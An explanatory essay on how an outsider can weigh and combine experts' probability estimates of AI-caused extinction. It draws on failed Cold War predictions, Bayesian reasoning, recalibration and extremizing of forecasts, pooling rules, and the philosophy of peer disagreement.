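The failed Cold War predictions show that eminent, well-informed people can be certain of a disaster that doesn't come, which is a good reason to discount certainty about AI. But anyone who treats the absence of nuclear war as evidence about AI itself assumes that the two dangers work alike, and they differ in several ways.

| | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
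|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Someone launches a weapon, on purpose or by mistake | Someone builds a system that people can't control, or misuses one that they can |
| Did the technology exist when people made the predictions? | Yes, from 1945 | Superintelligence did not |
| Does deterrence apply? | Yes, each side can retaliate | Perhaps between governments, but probably not against a superintelligence |
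| Do smaller failures give warning? | Yes, through false alarms and crises | Experts disagree |

National leaders had little to gain from a nuclear war and would probably have died in it. An AI company that builds a dangerous system expects to make money, and its staff may believe the system is safe. So 81 years of restraint by national leaders are weak evidence about whether companies will hold back. People also could not threaten a superintelligence with retaliation once it was stronger than they were. For both reasons, AI could be more dangerous than the nuclear record suggests.

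The comparison is harder still because superintelligence does not exist yet. C. P. Snow was worried about weapons that both sides already had, while extinction by AI would first require somebody to build a superintelligence. This extra step is a reason for a lower estimate, but it also means that the world has not yet survived a single year with the technology. With no trials and no disasters, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. The rule always gives this figure when there is no data, so it should not be taken as an estimate of the risk.

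Warnings matter because people can learn from them. The Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Joseph Carlsmith expects AI to cause visible accidents that prompt a similar response, but Nate Soares expects few such accidents.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* likens AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, because its disruption spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Its examples include disinformation that erodes trust, and it warns that all-or-nothing thinking made the arms race more dangerous. The nuclear winter comparison fits today's AI systems better than it fits the system Yudkowsky fears. It also provides no past frequency from which to estimate the risk, because there has never been a nuclear winter either.

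Some sceptics skip these comparisons and point out that predictions of doom have always failed, but anyone able to look back would find that record whether their ancestors were safe or only lucky. If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, and the few survivors of a slightly lesser disaster would probably not be keeping statistics on prophets. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, survival is still evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how many years people have survived, not on how many prophets were wrong. One uneventful year would refute a thousand people who all expected the world to end that year. Surviving those years is also evidence about comets, plagues and divine judgment, not about superintelligence.

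Suppose, generously, that every failed prophecy counts as a separate and comparable trial. After n failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next prophecy comes true at 1/(n + 2). A hundred failures give about 1%, and reaching 0.01% would take almost 10,000. The Cold War predictions are better evidence than religious ones in one respect, since most people would have survived a nuclear war and historians would have recorded the correct forecasts. But Mueller's collection is far too small to support a probability of one in ten thousand, even for nuclear war.

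### An expert's statement as evidence

The Cold War record is more useful for judging the people who make predictions. An expert's "99%" sums up what they know and how they reason, but a listener can treat it as evidence without adopting it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes Peter Morris's 1974 statement that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to say "99%" if AI were going to kill everyone than if it were not.

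Suppose an outsider starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears a specialist warn of the danger. If such specialists warn 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the warning triples the odds to 3 to 19, and the outsider should move to 14%. If they warn 90% of the time when it is real and 85% of the time when it isn't, the outsider should move only to 5.3%. If the outsider instead hears an expert say 0.01%, and such experts are three times as likely to say so when the danger isn't real as when it is, the outsider should move from 5% to 1.7%.

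On these assumptions, neither expert comes close to persuading the outsider of the number they stated. Moving from 5% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 1,881. For a statement to justify that, even an expert who never missed a real danger could raise a false alarm in no more than one of every 1,881 safe cases. Moving from 5% to 0.01% means dividing the odds by 526. In tests, people who were nearly certain have been wrong far too often for their word alone to justify either change.

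Even a factor of three may be too high, because people choose their fields partly based on what they already believe. Many AI safety researchers entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Their concern may be correct, but if they held it before they studied the subject, it is weak evidence of what they found. People who build AI systems are self-selected too, since few would choose that career if they expected it to lead to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's warning is more informative than most because he spent decades developing neural networks before he raised the alarm, so his choice of career can't explain his concern.

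Shared arguments weaken the evidence further. If ten alarmed experts had reached their views independently, and each statement tripled the odds, they would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise an outsider's estimate from 5% to 99.97%. If the same book had convinced all ten, they would count for about as much as one expert and raise the estimate only to 14%. Similarly, if each sceptic's statement divided the odds by three, ten independent sceptics would lower the estimate from 5% to about one in a million, but ten who all repeated that an AI has no desires would lower it only to 1.7%. The actual degree of independence among experts must lie somewhere between these cases, but nobody has measured it.

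An expert's reputation can also make a statement predictable. After publishing a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky would find it embarrassing to announce that the risk was 20%, and so would a scientist who has spent years calling the danger absurd. When either repeats a familiar position, a listener learns little about how they see the latest evidence. A change of mind would be much more informative, especially if the person lost friends or income over it. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic before warning the public, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people were wrong about nuclear war too.

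An outsider who discounts only one side's claims for financial interest will end up with a biased estimate, because money gives people reasons to exaggerate in both directions. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is and may hope for rules that burden its smaller rivals, while a company that calls its product safe may hope to avoid rules. Investors lose money if governments slow AI down, and authors and campaign groups who warn about AI depend on book sales and donations.

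Finally, the existence of an expert with an extreme opinion is almost no evidence for that opinion. Suppose 1% of AI researchers would be nearly certain of doom even in a perfectly safe world. Among 2,000 researchers, the chance of finding at least one is then practically 100%, as it would be in a dangerous world, so a journalist could find someone to quote in either. The share of researchers who hold the view can be evidence, which is one reason surveys are more informative than a list of famous names.

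### Correcting a stated probability

Instead of treating a number as testimony, one can try to correct it for overconfidence. Psychologists call this recalibration and often use the formula

t(p) = d·p^g / (d·p^g + (1 − p)^g)

where p is the stated probability and t(p) the corrected one. It is easier to follow in odds, because it raises the stated odds to the power g and multiplies the result by d. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* traces the simplest version, with d = 1, to a 1978 paper by Uday Karmarkar. If g is below 1, that version moves every probability toward 50%. If g is above 1, it moves them toward 0 or 100%.

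With d = 1 and g = 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds. A stated 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which become about 10 to 1, or 91%. A stated 0.01% has odds of 1 to 9,999, which become 1 to 100, or about 1%. The low estimate changes by a larger factor because it was more extreme. An equally extreme high estimate, 99.99%, would fall to 99%.

| Stated probability | g = 0.3 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.7 |
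|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| 99% | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| 99.5% | 83% | 93% | 98% |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. To estimate g, researchers need many forecasts of similar events with known outcomes, and no such forecasts exist for human extinction. Data on other subjects give very different values. The error rates in the 1977 quizzes imply a g of 0.22 for people who gave odds of 100 to 1 and 0.16 for those who gave a million to one. The error rate of Good Judgment Project volunteers who were 95% sure implies 0.75. A critic could therefore obtain very different corrections by choosing among these values.

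The choice of d matters just as much. Setting it to 1 treats 50% as the answer for someone who knows nothing, which makes sense for a quiz with two answers but not for most events. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is bolder than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) therefore choose d so that the formula moves forecasts toward or away from the forecasters' shared starting point.

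If the right starting point for AI extinction is 1% and g is still 0.5, a stated 99% falls to 50% instead of 91%, and a stated 0.01% rises only to 0.1%. With a starting point of 10%, the corrected figures are 77% and 0.33%. Anyone using the formula has to choose a starting probability for AI extinction, which is much of what the experts disagree about. The formula is therefore useful for testing how sensitive an estimate is to overconfidence, but it can't determine the right probability.

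### Why tournaments push forecasts outward

People who run forecasting tournaments usually make the opposite correction. They combine many forecasts and then move the result closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Barbara Mellers and colleagues extremized forecasts by more than 2,000 people in IARPA's tournament and found that this generally improved accuracy.

A group's average can be too cautious even when its members are too confident, so this doesn't contradict the evidence of overconfidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why. One reason is the end-of-scale effect, which pulls an average, but not a median, toward the middle. The other is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If five people all say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons should be more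 confident than any of them. If their evidence is independent and they all started from 50%, multiplying their five odds of 1.5 to 1 gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%. A combined forecast can therefore be more accurate if it falls outside the range of the individual forecasts (Satopää, 2014).

If all five people had read the same newspaper article, the answer should stay at 60%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing, and that the best combined forecast can even be less extreme than the average. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) recommends giving each expert's odds less influence when experts may be correlated. The hardest case is when experts share only some of their evidence. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated pairs of forecasters who shared one piece of evidence and each had another of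 their own. No single value of g corrected all the forecasts, because the right adjustment depended on what the shared evidence showed.

Professional forecasts don't always need extremizing. Ying Han and David Budescu applied a version of the formula to about 30,000 economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank and calculated the g that would have improved each forecast most. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for economic growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so the typical unemployment forecast should have been noticeably more cautious. In the tournament data, Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other people's.

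Extremizing can also move an estimate in the wrong direction if the starting point is wrong. Suppose a panel's combined estimate of AI extinction is 5% and an analyst extremizes it with g = 2. The formula pushes the estimate away from the starting point, so it lowers the 5% to 0.28% if the starting point is 50%, but raises it to 22% if the starting point is a base rate of 1%. AI experts also share many of their arguments, so there is little justification for extremizing their forecasts of extinction.

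### Averages, medians and odds

An outsider who wants one number must choose how to combine, or pool, the experts' estimates, even without correcting any of them first. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.01%, 5% and 95%. The ordinary mean is 33% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of the three odds is the cube root of their product. The odds of 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 cancel out, leaving the cube root of 1/9,999, which is about 1 to 21.5, or 4.4%.

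| Three experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 60% | 43% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 95% | 33% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 95% | 33% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 99.5% | 35% | 5% | 9.2% |
| 0%, 5%, 95% | 33% | 5% | 0% |

The three methods nearly agree for moderate probabilities, but at the extremes they can differ by a factor of more than 30. The mean barely changes whether the sceptic says one in ten thousand or one in a million, because both are close to zero, but the odds differ by a factor of 100. Pooling odds therefore gives great weight to differences between very small probabilities, which people judge worst, and a single answer of "zero" can override all the others.

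As with Bates's simulated risks, the mean is exactly right if one of the experts is right and the listener has no idea which. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If the probability that the answer is yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for using the mean when someone doesn't know which of two experts to trust.

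Taking the geometric mean of odds means treating a more extreme number as a sign of stronger evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that, for two forecasters who start from even odds, this method is exactly right if both rely on the same evidence, or if their evidence is independent but each exaggerates it, reporting odds of 16 to 1 when 4 to 1 would be justified. If their evidence is independent and neither exaggerates, the listener should multiply the odds without taking a root, so two reports of 80% combine to 94%. Multiplying the odds of the three experts on AI would give 0.01%, which would be absurd unless each knew something the others didn't and had judged it perfectly.

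Using the median means assuming that the order of the answers is informative but the distances between them are not. This suits a panel in which a few people exaggerate or make careless mistakes. But an extreme estimate gets no extra weight even when the expert has good reason for it. In the example, the median would be the same if the most worried expert had answered 6% instead of 99.5%.

Tammet and colleagues simulated bets to measure the cost of choosing the wrong rule. When two forecasters had independent evidence, a gambler who multiplied their odds could expect to have about 478 times as much money after 100 rounds as one who averaged their probabilities. When the forecasters were answering an ambiguous question like the one about Cambridge, the gambler who averaged made money and the one who multiplied lost it. For two forecasters, all these rules agree on whether an event is more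 likely than not, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions won't show the difference.

Forecasters of ordinary events can use past outcomes to choose how to combine estimates. Lichtendahl and colleagues, for example, fitted their own method to more than a million American home loans for which they knew who had defaulted. AI extinction has no past outcomes, so an outsider has to choose by considering why the experts disagree. Yudkowsky and LeCun seem to hold rival theories about how AI will behave, rather than separate pieces of evidence that a listener could add together. This favours taking the mean of the experts' estimates, but with unequal weights.

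If every expert gets equal weight, whoever chose the panel decides the answer. If seven more sceptics at 0.01% joined the three experts, the mean would fall from 33% to 10%, the geometric mean of odds from 4.4% to 0.06% and the median from 5% to 0.01%, even though all seven might have learned their view from the same teacher. If the weights instead reflect how plausible each theory is, adding people who repeat a theory makes little difference, but the listener still has to judge the theories, at least roughly.

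### Should the experts move toward each other?

Philosophers have asked what the experts themselves should do when they find that they disagree. The debate is mainly about epistemic peers, a term Kelly (2006) uses for people who are equally intelligent, careful and honest, and who know the same evidence and arguments on the question.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less sure of their own answer and consider the other's about as likely to be right. He considers this good news, because other people's opinions give people a chance to catch their own mistakes.

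Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two peers answer a hundred questions and disagree about twenty. If one of them always trusted her own answer more, she could conclude from the disagreements alone that she was the better judge, which Elga calls absurd.

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment about nearly everything interesting, since intelligent friends disagree about politics, religion and much else. Elga denies this because opponents in such disputes usually disagree about many related questions too, which gives each a reason to doubt that the other is a peer on the subject. This reply may protect the view from absurdity, but it also makes it easy for AI experts to dismiss each other's estimates. An alarmed researcher can say that the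 sceptics don't understand how developers train AI systems, and a sceptic can say that the alarmed trust long chains of argument too much.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it leaves out what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%, but two careless people say 60% and 80%. If they split the difference at 70%, their new belief is reasonable on the equal weight view, although neither of them had a good reason for it. On Kelly's "total evidence view", people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who judged the evidence correctly should then change their estimate less than someone who misjudged it. This is hard to apply because both usually think they judged it correctly.

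The philosopher Brian Weatherson raises another problem for the equal weight view. Since capable philosophers reject the view, supporters who follow its advice should apparently become less sure of it.

The sceptics and worried experts who debated AI risk in 2023 were closer to being peers than most people who disagree, since they had read the same arguments. But Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the work of the philosopher Jonathan Matheson notes that, in everyday disputes, it is hard to tell who is a peer and people never share all their evidence. The same was true here, because most of the sceptics had proven forecasting records and the worried participants knew more about AI. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, so they did not give each other equal weight. To do so, they would also have had to choose a pooling rule, because the mean of those figures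 is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

An outsider can't use Kelly's view directly without working out which expert has read the evidence correctly. But the dispute gives the outsider a reason to check whether a published probability already allows for other people's opinions. Suppose an expert's own reasoning leads her to 90%, but she reports 40% out of respect for her critics. An outsider who then averages her 40% with the critics' estimates counts the critics' opinions twice. Yudkowsky, at 99.5%, has plainly made no large adjustment of this kind, and neither have the experts who answer zero, so anyone who combines their estimates has to make the whole adjustment.
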